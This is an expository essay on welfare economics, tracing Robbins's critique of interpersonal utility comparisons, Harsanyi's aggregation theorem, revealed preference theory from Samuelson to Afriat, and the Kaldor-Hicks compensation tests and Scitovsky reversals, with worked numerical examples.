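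Robbins also continued to treat people as equals when he thought about policy. In 1938 he replied to the economist Roy Harrod in a short comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted in 1997), and stressed how little their differences mattered in practice. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes the comment at length. Robbins described his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and thought that political calculations that do not treat people as if they were equal are, in most cases, "morally revolting". He only wanted economists to state their assumption, by saying that a transfer increases social welfare if people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. He thought the justification for assuming this was "more ethical than scientific".

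Mises Wire uses the comment against the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote that Robbins had persuaded economists that comparisons between people are "meaningless". The correction is fair to Robbins's position in 1938, but Putnam's reading is understandable because the *Essay* had said "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people". *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Drakopoulos, 1989) separately classifies economists who thought comparisons normative but accepted them as a basis for policy, and Robbins's 1938 position fits that category well. Many later economists were stricter, and Ng (1997) still found the profession strongly biased against making any such comparisons.

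The assumption of equal capacity is also odd to defend on ethical grounds. If the man in the caste example were right, a utilitarian who weights every unit of satisfaction equally would have to favour his caste, because its members turn income into satisfaction ten times as well. Robbins avoids this by assuming equal capacity whatever the facts. Someone who objects to privilege could argue more directly that people have equal claims even if they differ in how much they feel. Ackerman (1997), in *Utility and Welfare II*, quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who points out that inequality between rich and poor is mainly a matter of "who owns what", which we can discover without looking into people's minds.

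Robbins concluded more broadly that economics and ethics could only stand side by side, because no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, replies that this principle restricts only theories whose premises are all factual. An economist who starts with factual and ethical premises can validly derive conclusions of both kinds. Robbins's preferred wording in 1938 is an example, since it combines an ethical assumption about equal capacity with facts about incomes to reach a conclusion about taxes. He wanted economists to explore the consequences of such assumptions, so the remaining dispute is mostly about whether to call the whole exercise economics.

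### Knowledge of other minds

*10 remarks on the foundations of welfare economics* (2021) calls Robbins's scepticism "a species of solipsism", the view that a person can know only their own mind. Robbins argued that A cannot measure what happens in B's mind by introspection. But A's introspection also cannot show that B has a toothache, or that B has a mind at all. If this is a good reason to give up comparing satisfactions, it seems an equally good reason to give up every other belief about what other people feel. It would even undermine the test Robbins accepted, which was to ask B what he prefers, because B's answer tells us about his inner experience only if his words are evidence of it.

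Robbins could answer that his doubt is narrower, since he never denied that B has satisfactions or ranks them. We can predict what B will buy if we know that B prefers bread to oil, but supposing that B feels everything ten times as strongly as A adds nothing to our predictions, as Jevons had already seen.

The economist John Harsanyi addressed this narrower doubt in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He argued that if two people are alike in every relevant respect we can observe, we are not justified in supposing that they differ in some hidden way. We already rely on this rule when we believe that other people have minds, and giving it up leads to solipsism.

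Harsanyi's rule requires the man in the caste example to offer some evidence, such as a difference in behaviour or in the nervous system, though it does not prove him wrong. We treat most claims about hidden differences this way, and we do not usually call the result a value judgement. The rule helps less when people visibly differ. If one patient groans and another with the same injury lies still, we have to decide whether the quiet one feels less pain or only shows less.

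### Evidence from behaviour and circumstances

In *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950), the Oxford economist Ian Little argued that everyday comparisons of satisfaction are judgements of fact. When we say that one man is happier than another, we rely on their behaviour and what we know of their circumstances, and we may be mistaken.

For example, suppose a nurse has one dose of painkiller left. She gives it to a patient with a crushed leg because she thinks he is in more pain than a patient with a bruised thumb. If she then learns that nerve damage has left the leg numb, she will change her mind about who was in more pain without needing to change any of her moral views. This suggests that her first judgement was factual.

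Robbins could reply that the nurse is relying on a convention that similar injuries and similar groans go with similar pains. She is relying on an assumption, but the fact that different societies make different assumptions does not show that there is no fact to discover, since societies have also disagreed about the causes of disease. If we allow doctors to assume that the same symptoms usually have the same cause, it is hard to see why the nurse's assumption should turn her diagnosis into a moral judgement.

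Economists who deny that comparisons between people are possible often have to answer extreme cases. David Friedman's *In Defense of Cardinal Utility* quotes a defender of the Austrian school whose incredulous colleagues ask whether he really cannot tell that a sandwich does more for a starving person than rat poison does for a sleeping one. He answers that they are using "utility" in its everyday sense, while his theory uses it in a formal one. This protects the theory but leaves the everyday comparison as plausible as before. Friedman adds that ordinal utility does not rule out comparisons between people, because a single ranking could cover everyone.

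We may be able to compare people's satisfaction easily in extreme cases but not at all in others. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, proposes a mathematical model in which we can rank some pairs of people's mental and physical states but not others. Approximate knowledge of this kind may be enough to judge a policy. The £100 transfer raises total utility if B's scale is less than 1.86 times A's. Someone who is confident that the factor lies between 0.5 and 1.5 can therefore say that the transfer raises the total, while someone who can only place it between 0.5 and 10 cannot.

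Comparing satisfaction is easier between large groups if people's sensitivities vary at random, because the average rich person and the average poor person will then be much alike. Pigou hoped this would hold for Birmingham and Leeds. This reasoning doesn't apply to Robbins's caste example, where the alleged difference is between the groups themselves. But if whole groups did differ, we could reasonably expect to find evidence of it.

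### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi also described how someone might make comparisons between people. In his example, an observer has to choose between two policies without knowing who he will be under either. He has an equal chance of becoming each member of society, with that person's income, health and tastes, so he has to compare being one person under one policy with being another person under the other. If his ranking of such gambles meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, he will prefer the policy with the higher average utility, calculated with his own utility numbers for being each person.

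In the same article, Harsanyi proved a theorem that does not need this observer. He assumed that each person's ranking of lotteries meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, that society's ranking meets them too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. It follows that social welfare, W, is a weighted sum of individual utilities (we can ignore a constant, which does not affect the ranking):

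W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

The last assumption makes W depend only on the list of individual utilities, since two lotteries with the same list must be equally good for society. If a fair coin decides between lotteries X and Y, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities from X and Y. Society also evaluates lotteries by expected utility, so W for the coin toss must be halfway between its values for X and Y. For this to hold for every pair of lotteries, W cannot curve as the individual utilities change, so it must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant. If society also prefers one lottery to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody objects, we can choose weights that are all positive.

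Robbins could accept all of this, because the theorem requires adding up weighted utilities but does not determine the weights. If we double all of Ben's utility numbers, which changes nothing about Ben, and halve his weight, society's ranking stays the same. A weight therefore both converts Ben's arbitrary unit into a common one and expresses how much his satisfaction should count. The man who thinks that his caste feels ten times as much and a man who thinks that its feelings matter ten times as much could write down the same formula.

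The impartial observer supplies the weights from his own judgement. When he imagines being Ben, he is supposed to adopt Ben's ranking of lotteries, so the numbers he gives Ben's possible lives can differ from Ben's own only in their zero and unit. The unit he chooses determines Ben's weight. A second observer could respect everyone's ranking just as faithfully and choose different units. Harsanyi expected observers with enough information to agree, because the same psychological laws govern how everyone's character and circumstances shape what they want and feel.

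John Broome has objected that this argument confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. For example, a scholar and an athlete could both understand exactly how upbringing and talent made each of them what he is. Each might still prefer his own life, and their shared psychology would not determine whose preference the observer should use.

The utilities in Harsanyi's sum also come from choices between lotteries, so they reflect each person's attitude to risk as well as the strength of their preferences. If Ben counts as gaining little from a large amount of money only because he dislikes gambling, the weighted sum may not measure total satisfaction. Harsanyi does show that people who accept his assumptions must add utilities in some proportion. To fix the proportion, they need the kind of evidence that Little described and a moral judgement about whose satisfaction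 counts.

### Scientific progress or a different question

Cooter and Rappoport, in *Were the Ordinalists Wrong About Welfare Economics?* (1984), dispute the view, often held by economists, that it was a scientific correction to stop comparing people's satisfaction. They argue that the ordinalists changed the questions economists asked and did not find better answers to the old ones. As Ackerman summarises their account, Marshall, Pigou and others belonged to a "material welfare" school, which thought people's basic needs were similar enough to compare the average utility of the rich with that of the poor. The ordinalists emphasised how unpredictably individual desires differ, and wanted to explain people's choices.

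Robbins's own book supports this reading. He begins by attacking the definition of economics as the study of the causes of material welfare, which he associates above all with the London economist Edwin Cannan. He defines it instead as the study of how people use scarce means that have alternative uses. Scarantino quotes Robbins's recollection that his doubts began when he was asked to lecture to army officers on the economics of war and realised that the subject fell outside Cannan's definition, as did the concerts and plays that also interested him.

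If the two schools were asking different questions, a proof that the theory of demand can do without comparisons between people is no objection to an economist who studies poverty. Robbins's argument is harder to set aside, because the redistribution argument compares the rich with the poor however we define economics. Defenders of redistribution therefore still need some evidence for the third line of their argument. Studying basic needs may help them find it, since hunger and illness are easier to compare between groups than the pleasure people get from concerts.

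Davis (1990), in *Cooter and Rappoport on the Normative*, agrees with Cooter and Rappoport that the research agenda changed but thinks they misdescribe the moral side of the change. In a later exchange with Little, they had argued that every theory persuades people by selecting what to study, so material welfare economics is no more and no less normative than ordinalism. Davis objects that this makes every theory normative and doesn't explain how the two schools differ. He distinguishes merely controversial claims, such as that people's wants have no limit, from claims about what is good for people. One of his examples of the second kind is the ordinalists' proposition that people are better off in one situation than in another if and only if they prefer it. Economists who refused to compare satisfactions because that involved a value judgement were therefore still making a value judgement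 when they equated being better off with getting what one prefers.

Davis attributes much of the change to emotivism, the theory that moral judgements express feelings and are neither true nor false. He compares Robbins's remark that we could not prove the man in the caste example wrong with the philosopher A. J. Ayer's view that moral argument ends once people agree on the facts. But Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* appeared in 1936, after both editions of the *Essay*, and Robbins named the German sociologist Max Weber as his authority for keeping values out of science. Emotivism may explain why later economists found Robbins persuasive, but it is less likely to explain why he wrote what he did. The same is true of behaviourism, which Ackerman includes among the reasons for the ordinalists' success, since Robbins despised it. Hennipman's *A New Look at the Ordinalist Revolution* (1988)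 also responded to Cooter and Rappoport, and Rappoport replied the same year.

Robbins claimed in 1932 to be stating "the common property of most modern economists". Scarantino finds, however, that the reaction in academic journals was largely negative, and that many critics understood Robbins but doubted that economists could or should keep values out of their subject. Scarantino dates the shift towards Robbins's position to 1939, when Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who had belonged to Robbins's circle at the London School of Economics, tried to judge policies without comparing people's satisfaction.

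The historian Roger Backhouse argues in *Robbins and Welfare Economics* (2009) that Pigou was not Robbins's target, contrary to the familiar account, repeated by Mises Wire, in which Robbins exposed a fallacy in Pigou. The *Essay* gives Backhouse some support, since in the pages on redistribution Robbins cites Edgeworth and Cannan as authorities for the argument and does not mention Pigou. In *Revisiting the history of welfare economics*, Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa (2020) also challenge the belief that earlier economists judged society by individuals' ordinal utilities alone.

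Robbins's objection applies to Pigou's argument, whether or not he had Pigou in mind. But Pigou had said openly that his rich and poor person were "of similar temperament", which is close to what Robbins asked economists to do in 1938. Pigou presumed that large groups of people really are alike, so evidence about them could have changed his mind, whereas Robbins adopted equality as an ethical assumption, which such evidence could neither support nor refute.

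## Revealed preference: replacing states of mind with consistent choices

Robbins wanted economists to stop comparing people's satisfaction, but he saw no way to explain prices without referring to what people think and want. Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, tried to explain demand without doing so. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), he complained that even the latest theory showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Hicks and Allen had replaced quantities of utility with indifference curves, but nobody can observe those directly either. "Why should one believe in the increasing rate of marginal substitution", Samuelson asked, except because it leads to plausible predictions about demand? If that is the only reason to believe it, using it to explain demand is circular.

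Samuelson proposed to start from observable prices, incomes and purchases, and to require only that a person's purchases not conflict with one another. According to Hands's *The Road to Rationalization*, the original purpose was to move the theory of consumer choice entirely away from mental states such as preference and utility.

### The weak axiom

Suppose Clara spends all her money on bread and oil. On her first shopping trip, bread costs £2 a loaf and oil £1 a pint, and she buys three loaves and four pints, or (3, 4) for short, for £10. She could have bought (2, 5) for £9, so economists say that her choice reveals a preference for (3, 4) over (2, 5). On her second trip, bread costs £1 and oil £2. She buys (2, 5) for £12, although (3, 4) would have cost only £11. Her second choice therefore reveals the opposite preference.

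Samuelson's requirement, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules out such pairs of choices. If a person buys one bundle when they could afford another, they must never buy the second when they could afford the first. Let p·x be the cost of bundle x at prices p. If a person buys x at prices p and a different bundle y at prices q, then p·y ≤ p·x implies q·x > q·y.

If Clara had only £8 on the second trip and bought (4, 2), she would not violate the axiom. On the first trip (4, 2) would have cost exactly £10, so she revealed a preference for (3, 4) over it. At the new prices (3, 4) costs £11, which she cannot afford, so buying (4, 2) is consistent with the same ranking. If she had £12 and left £4 unspent, however, she would be passing over (3, 4) when she could afford it, and we would have to count the savings as a third good to avoid a contradiction.

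The axiom is enough to derive a version of the law of demand, without using utility or indifference. Suppose prices change from p to q, and Clara's income changes so that she can just afford her old bundle x. If she spends the same money on a different bundle y, q·y = q·x. She has bought y when she could have bought x, so the axiom requires that y was too expensive at the old prices, which means p·y > p·x. Subtracting gives (q − p)·(y − x) < 0. If only the price of bread has risen, q − p is positive for bread and zero for oil, so she must be buying less bread.

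### Using purchases to draw indifference curves

Ten years later, in *Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference* (1948), Samuelson used purchases to work out a person's indifference curves. Clara's first purchase shows that she ranks (3, 4) above everything else she could have bought for £10. If she prefers more to less, she also ranks every bundle with more bread and more oil above (3, 4). Her indifference curve through (3, 4) must run between these two regions, and purchases at other prices narrow the gap. For example, suppose bread and oil both cost £1, and she buys (2, 7) when she could have bought (3, 4) for £7. Then (2, 7) and every larger bundle also lie above the curve.

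In 1938 Samuelson seemed to want to do without preferences, but a method for revealing them assumes that they exist. Historians disagree about whether he changed his mind. Wong, in *The Foundation of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, challenges the belief that Samuelson's contributions are consistent with one another. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, replies that Samuelson supported ordinal utility from about mid-1938, and that it is misleading to picture him as a behaviourist who wanted to free economics from utility. Another of Samuelson's 1938 papers, which Wong quotes in *A New Theory*, gives Moscati some support. In it Samuelson presented his postulates as the basis for a theory with "all the elements of the previous analysis". He may have cared more about putting the old results on firmer ground than about abolishing preferences.

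### Cycles of three or more choices

With three or more goods, a person's purchases can satisfy the weak axiom and still fit no ranking of bundles. Suppose Clara also buys tea and has £10 to spend on each of three days. Bundle A is two loaves, one pint and two packets of tea, written (2, 1, 2). Bundle B is (2, 2, 1) and bundle C is (1, 2, 2).

| Prices of bread, oil and tea | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Clara buys |
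|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1, £2, £3 | £10 | £9 | £11 | A |
| £3, £1, £2 | £11 | £10 | £9 | B |
| £2, £3, £1 | £9 | £11 | £10 | C |

Any two of these choices are consistent with each other. For example, Clara buys A when she could have bought B, but when she buys B she cannot afford A. Together, however, her choices reveal a preference for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, and no ranking can fit all three preferences.

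In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker ruled out such cycles with the strong axiom. If a chain of choices of any length leads from x to y, as Clara's leads from A through B to C, the person must never buy y when x is affordable. With only two goods, the weak axiom is enough to prevent longer cycles, so the example needs a third good, tea. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) explains that Houthakker's result made ordinal utility and revealed preference equivalent for the study of demand. Samuelson's theory had begun as an alternative to ordinal utility, but it now placed the same restrictions on what people buy.

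### What a finite record of purchases can show

Houthakker's result concerns what a person would buy at every combination of prices and income, but economists observe only a finite number of purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a buyer who always wants more of something could have made a finite set of purchases by maximising some utility function, unless the purchases contain a certain kind of cycle. In such a cycle, as in the table, each purchase reveals a preference for the bundle bought over the next one in the cycle, and at least one of the bundles passed over was strictly cheaper than the one bought. Afriat's condition is slightly weaker than the strong axiom because it allows ties.

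Afriat also showed how to construct the utility function. We give each purchase a utility and a positive number for the value of an extra pound. The utility of any other bundle in the record must not exceed the utility of that purchase plus the value of the extra money the other bundle would have cost. For Clara's consistent purchases, we can give (3, 4) a utility of 3 and (4, 2) a utility of 0, and value a pound at 1 both times. At the second trip's prices (3, 4) costs £3 more than (4, 2), so its utility may be as high as 3. At the first trip's prices the two bundles cost the same, so the utility of (4, 2) must not exceed 3. Both conditions hold, and for x loaves and y pints they give the function

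U(x, y) = the smaller of 2x + y − 7 and x + 2y − 8.

With £10 on the first trip, 2x + y is at most 10, so U is at most 3, and (3, 4) reaches that maximum. With £8 on the second, x + 2y is at most 8, so U is at most 0, and (4, 2) reaches that maximum. Clara therefore buys as if she were maximising U. No such numbers exist for her contradictory purchases of (3, 4) and (2, 5). When she bought either bundle, the other was £1 cheaper, so each would need a lower utility than the other.

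Other functions fit the consistent purchases equally well. If we value a pound at 2 on the first trip, we get the smaller of 4x + 2y − 17 and x + 2y − 8. U ranks six pints of oil and no bread (−1) above six loaves and no oil (−2). The new function reverses that order, giving the oil −5 and the bread −2. Squaring Ann's utility numbers left her ranking unchanged, but these two functions produce different rankings, so Clara's two purchases determine only part of hers.

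Afriat's construction also bears on Samuelson's question about the marginal rate of substitution. It always produces indifference curves that meet Hicks and Allen's condition, apart from straight stretches where the rate stays constant. If any suitable utility function fits a record of purchases at fixed prices, one with this shape fits it too. An economist can therefore assume the condition knowing that no such record will refute it, but this is no reason to think it is true.

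Passing Afriat's test may also mean little. If prices never change and only Clara's income grows, she cannot fail it, because she could not have afforded her later bundles when she made her earlier purchases. The test is demanding only when prices change enough that she can afford some of the same bundles on different trips. Demuynck and Hjertstrand survey newer tests based on the theorem, including one for households whose members have their own preferences. Computer scientists later worked on the related problem of inferring goals from behaviour, which they call inverse reinforcement learning.

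### Whether preferences are choices

*Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* (Hands, 2014) describes revealed preference as a broad framework containing several theories. Its supporters may claim that preferences are choices, that choices are evidence of preferences, or that the theory of choice needs no psychology. An economist can accept any one of these claims without accepting the others.

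Those who identify preferences with choices usually do so only within economics. As Beck points out, an economist who tells a waiter that she prefers red wine can be describing her state of mind, as long as she remembers that "prefers" in her models describes only a pattern of choices.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that we cannot tell what people prefer from what they choose unless we know what they believe. He gives the example of Romeo, who finds Juliet in her tomb, thinks she is dead and drinks poison. She has only taken a sleeping potion, and he could have waited for her to wake. If we identify his preferences with his choices among the options he really had, he preferred death to life with Juliet. He obviously preferred life with Juliet, but he did not know he could have it.

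Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, recommends abandoning the notion of revealed preference. He thinks economists were right to want testable theories but wrong to infer that such theories must avoid subjective states. Game theory needs preferences between outcomes that no single player can choose. Voters, for instance, choose how to vote but not who wins, and we usually explain their votes by which candidate they want to win.

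One reply is to describe options as the chooser sees them. Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) accepts that economists need this "limited mentalism" about options but argues that they can still treat preferences as patterns of choice. On her approach, Romeo chooses between death and life without Juliet, and his choice reveals that he prefers death. Economists have to know what he believes to describe his options this way, but they don't need to know anything about love or grief.

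Thoma requires an option's description to fit the chooser's beliefs and to include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the choice. Beck objects that the second requirement brings motives back in. Romeo has many beliefs about the tomb, and we include Juliet's death but not the colour of the stone because he cares only about the death. Thoma could answer that we can find out which features matter by observing which ones change people's choices, without asking why. That would meet Beck's objection, but we would still have to find out what people believe.

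An example from the philosopher Francesco Guala shows why this is a problem for anyone who wants to rely only on what we can observe. Vincent and Tony eat at the same pizzeria. Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers another one that he wrongly believes is closed. If we describe their options as Thoma proposes, they have made different choices, but an observer would see no difference.

Guala thinks that preferences are dispositions to choose, which depend on beliefs. A person can prefer toast to bran flakes without ever having revealed it by choosing between them, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. This view also lets us ascribe preferences to committees and animals, whose dispositions may have different causes. It keeps the close connection between preference and choice but gives up the claim that they are identical.

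### Why consistency should matter

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen (1973) asked why we should expect people's choices to be consistent if no preferences underlie them. A stable ranking of bundles would explain why Clara does not choose (3, 4) over (2, 5) on one trip and the reverse on the next. If she has no ranking, it is hard to see why her second choice should have anything to do with her first. Sen thought economists found the axioms plausible because they were already interpreting them as claims about preference.

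Sen (1993) later went further, arguing in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Choices, unlike statements, cannot contradict each other by themselves. Suppose a guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but declines when there is only one. He has chosen an apple over nothing and then nothing over an apple, which violates the weak axiom. His choices make sense once we know that he thinks it rude to take the last apple. Sugden (1991) similarly observes that choices are consistent or inconsistent only relative to some theory.

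We could save the axiom by treating the last apple as a different option from one of two apples. But if every difference between situations created a new option, (3, 4) on Clara's second trip would be a different option from (3, 4) on her first, and no two choices could conflict. To test the axiom, we therefore have to decide which differences she might care about. Thoma's requirement helps little, because any change in what Clara buys might be due to something she noticed on the second trip.

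### Choices as evidence

The claim that choices are evidence of preferences is much easier to accept. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare mental states to electrons, which scientists cannot observe directly but regard as real. On this view, Clara's purchases are good evidence of her preferences, just as a track in a detector is good evidence of a particle, but we need other assumptions to interpret them.

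*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* discusses a gambler who watches a series of coin tosses and accepts a lower payoff to bet that the next toss will break the pattern. For example, after five tails she might choose a bet that pays £9 on heads over one that pays £10 on tails. She may value money more when it comes with heads, or she may wrongly believe that heads is due. The second explanation is far more plausible because we assume that people do not care which side of a coin pays them, but the bet alone does not rule out the first.

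Even when we know what a person believes, their choices may not reveal their preferences. Berneman's (2016) *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* argues that beliefs and preferences together are not enough to determine choice. Hausman avoids this problem by defining preferences as total evaluations, which cover everything relevant to a choice except beliefs and constraints. A guest who wants an apple but declines it out of politeness therefore prefers, in Hausman's sense, to decline.

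### Economics without psychology

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005, published in a book in 2008), Gul and Pesendorfer defend the separation of economics from psychology. They argue that economic models make claims about choices and none about the brain, so neuroscience cannot refute them. A scan showing that Clara's brain responds more strongly to (2, 5) than to (3, 4) would not refute a model that correctly predicts that she buys (3, 4). Gul and Pesendorfer still accept that psychology can give economists ideas for their models, as *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) points out.

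Econlib (2006) agrees that findings in one field cannot contradict those in another if the two are about entirely different things, just as a study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But it objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating economics from psychology by definition. *How mindless is standard economics really?* replies that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, and has content that no choice procedure could reveal.

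Psychology is most useful when economists want to predict choices in new circumstances. Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives the example of a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days because she likes the taste, but tea before an important meeting to keep calm. Beck asks what would happen if we observed her only on ordinary days. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would summarise everything we had seen, but would wrongly predict coffee on the day of a meeting. Gul and Pesendorfer could say that we should observe her choices on meeting days too. Until we do, knowing that coffee makes her nervous would improve our prediction.

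The example also matters for whether preferences can explain choices. If the woman's preference for coffee is only a pattern in her choices, then saying that she drinks coffee because she prefers it seems to mean that she drinks it because she drinks it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation need not name a cause and can work by bringing many facts under one pattern. We do learn something from a pattern covering thousands of purchases that we wouldn't learn from a list of them. But to know whether the pattern will continue, we usually need some idea of what produces it, which here includes the effect of coffee on her nerves.

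Economists can derive the law of demand and test purchases for consistency without any theory of the mind, as Samuelson and Afriat did. Their results don't show whether the purchases are good for the buyer. Clara's purchases would fit the same utility function whether she was buying the oil for a neighbour or it was making her ill. Someone who always chose the more painful of two options could satisfy both the weak and the strong axiom.

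## Judging policies without comparing people: Pareto, compensation tests and Arrow

A theory of what people buy does not tell governments which policies to adopt. If Robbins was right, economists also cannot, as scientists, choose between policies by weighing one person's gain against another's loss. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) admitted that not long before he would have agreed to leave policy advice out of economics. He now thought this "rather a dreadful thing to have to accept", and he looked for a way to judge policies without comparing people.

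Hicks thought that Pigou's case for his policies relied on three doubtful steps. First, Pigou assumed that economic welfare and social welfare in general go together, which critics could dismiss as the outlook of certain classes at certain times. Second, he compared the satisfactions that different people get from their wealth. Robbins had refused to make such comparisons, and Hicks sided with Robbins. Third, Pigou should have maximised the total of consumers' surplus, the amount buyers would have been willing to pay for goods beyond what they did pay. Because this total is awkward to handle, he used the value of national output instead, "which is not the same thing at all".

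Hicks saw an economy as a means of satisfying wants, so he thought economists should be able to judge how well it works. But everyone has their own wants, and he compared the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An economist could ignore them and use one of his own, but Hicks called this "the way of the prophet and the social reformer". The economist could also average the readings, as Marshall, Edgeworth and Pigou had done, but he would then have to choose a weight for each, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer any set of weights, including equal ones. He therefore turned to cases that need no averaging.

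### Changes that nobody loses by

A change is a Pareto improvement if it gives at least one person an outcome they rank higher and gives nobody an outcome they rank lower. We can then say that the group is better off without deciding how much weight each person should get, because nobody has lost. A situation is Pareto optimal if no such improvement is possible.

Suppose Ann would give up three pints of oil for another loaf, and Ben would give up a loaf for one pint. If Ann gives Ben two pints for a loaf, each ends up with a combination of goods they rank higher. Two people can gain from trade whenever they hold both goods and have different marginal rates of substitution, so in an optimum their rates must be equal. Under perfect competition, where nobody can influence prices, all buyers adjust their purchases to the same prices, which makes their rates equal. Hicks used this reasoning to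 explain when private enterprise could reach an optimum, and noted that private enterprise can fail to do so when people affect one another in ways that nobody pays for.

The Pareto criterion ranks very few policies. Suppose A and B have ten loaves to share, and each wants as many as possible. There are eleven ways to share whole loaves without waste, and none is a Pareto improvement on another, even if one person starts with everything. Moving to a Pareto optimum is not always a Pareto improvement either. If A has four loaves, B has five and one goes to waste, giving all ten to A would reach an optimum, but B would lose five.

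Agreement also becomes rarer as the number of people grows. If a policy is equally likely to help or harm each person, independently of the others, the chance that everyone gains or everyone loses is a half for two people, 1 in 512 for ten and 1 in 524,288 for twenty. Real interests are not independent, but there is still reason to expect conflict because, as Hicks argued, almost any change in policy alters prices, which helps people on one side of a market and hurts those on the other.

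The American economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), argued that the criterion is not enough even when everyone could gain. Abolishing a tax on one commodity could make everybody better off if the government also redistributed income. But many redistributions would achieve this, each dividing the gain differently, and the government has to choose one before it can act. Arrow also saw no reason to consider only changes that harm nobody, unless we think the existing distribution deserves protection on ethical grounds.

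### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Kaldor and Hicks tried to extend the criterion to policies that harm some people. Kaldor's example was the British Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain until 1846. Repeal made food cheaper but cost landlords money. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if we treat everyone as equal in some sense. Kaldor replied in 1939 that no comparison between people was needed. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' *Welfare Economics* (1987) quotes his view that it is "quite sufficient" to show that the rest of the community would still be better off even if the losers were fully compensated.

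Suppose consumers would pay up to £10 million for repeal, and landlords would need £6 million to be as well off as before. If consumers gave the landlords £7 million, both groups would gain. Repeal therefore passes the compensation test, whether or not anyone pays the £7 million.

Hicks thought that whether to compensate the losers was a question of distribution, on which there could be no generally acceptable principle. But he wrote that past reforms had left "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name", and advised economists to consider every reform together with some measure of compensation. Since the taxes needed to fund compensation might reduce output, economists should count that loss too, and would probably have to reject some reforms that promised only small gains.

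If the gainers compensate the losers, the reform and the payment together are a Pareto improvement, and we need no further test. If they do not, some people are worse off, and we cannot call the result better overall without judging that the gains matter more than the losses. Hicks could reply that he claimed only that the economy had become more efficient, but a government deciding whether to repeal a tax without compensation still has to decide whether the extra efficiency is worth the harm to the losers.

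### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass the compensation test. Suppose A and B consume bread and oil, where (2, 0) means two loaves and no oil. In state 1, A has (2, 0) and B has (0, 1). In state 2, A has (1, 0) and B has (0, 2). A prefers (1, 1) to (2, 0), and B prefers (1, 1) to (0, 2).

| | A has | B has |
|---|---|---|
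| State 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| State 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| State 2 after B gives A a pint | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| State 1 after A gives B a loaf | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

If we move from state 1 to state 2, B gains a pint and A loses a loaf. B could give A the extra pint, which would leave B as well off as in state 1 and A better off, so the move passes. But if we then move back, A could give B the extra loaf, which would leave A as well off as in state 2 and B better off, so the move back passes too.

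This can happen even when A and B have nothing to gain from trading. Suppose A thinks a loaf of bread is worth two pints of oil, while B thinks a pint is worth two loaves. In state 1, A has one loaf, and B has three loaves and two pints. In state 2, A has two loaves and two pints, and B has two pints. We could redistribute the goods in state 2 so that A has one loaf, as in state 1, and B has one loaf and four pints, which B prefers to three loaves and two pints. We could also redistribute the goods in state 1 so that A has three loaves, which A values as much as two loaves and two pints, and B has one loaf and two pints, which B prefers to two pints alone. Both are possible because state 1 has more bread and state 2 has more oil, and which total counts as larger depends on who receives the goods.

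Scitovsky proposed a stricter test, which also requires that the losers could not have bribed the gainers to give up the change. This prevents the contradiction, but neither move in the table passes, so the test does not rank the two states. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* notes that lawyers and philosophers have used the reversals to challenge benefit–cost analysis, in which officials compare a project's gains and losses in money.

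### Why adding up money favours the rich

Officials usually apply the test by asking how much people would pay for a change, or how much they would need to be paid to accept it. Suppose a town can build a park near A, who has £40,000 a year, or near B, who has £10,000. They have the same tastes, and each would give up one per cent of their income for the park, so A would pay £400 and B £100. A could compensate B and still gain, so building the park near A passes the test. If A and B swapped incomes and kept their tastes, building it near B would pass instead.

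This example does not depend on comparing their satisfaction, but if we allow such comparisons, we can calculate how much more A counts. The most a person would pay for a small benefit is roughly the utility it gives them divided by the marginal utility of their money. Adding up these payments therefore weights each person's utility by one divided by that marginal utility. If both people's utility is the logarithm of their income on a common scale, the marginal utility of money is one divided by income, so each person's weight equals their income. The park adds about 0.01 to the utility of whoever gets it, but A's gain counts four times as much as B's.

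Hicks had criticised Marshall and Pigou for ignoring the difference in the marginal utility of money between rich and poor, but anyone who uses his test without paying compensation ignores it too. If A paid B £200 for the park, both would be better off and the weights would not matter. If A pays nothing, the town has given the park to the person with more money. Defenders of the test sometimes answer that, over many policies, most people's gains will make up for their losses. That might be true when gains and losses fall at random, but if the town places every amenity this way, B will keep losing.

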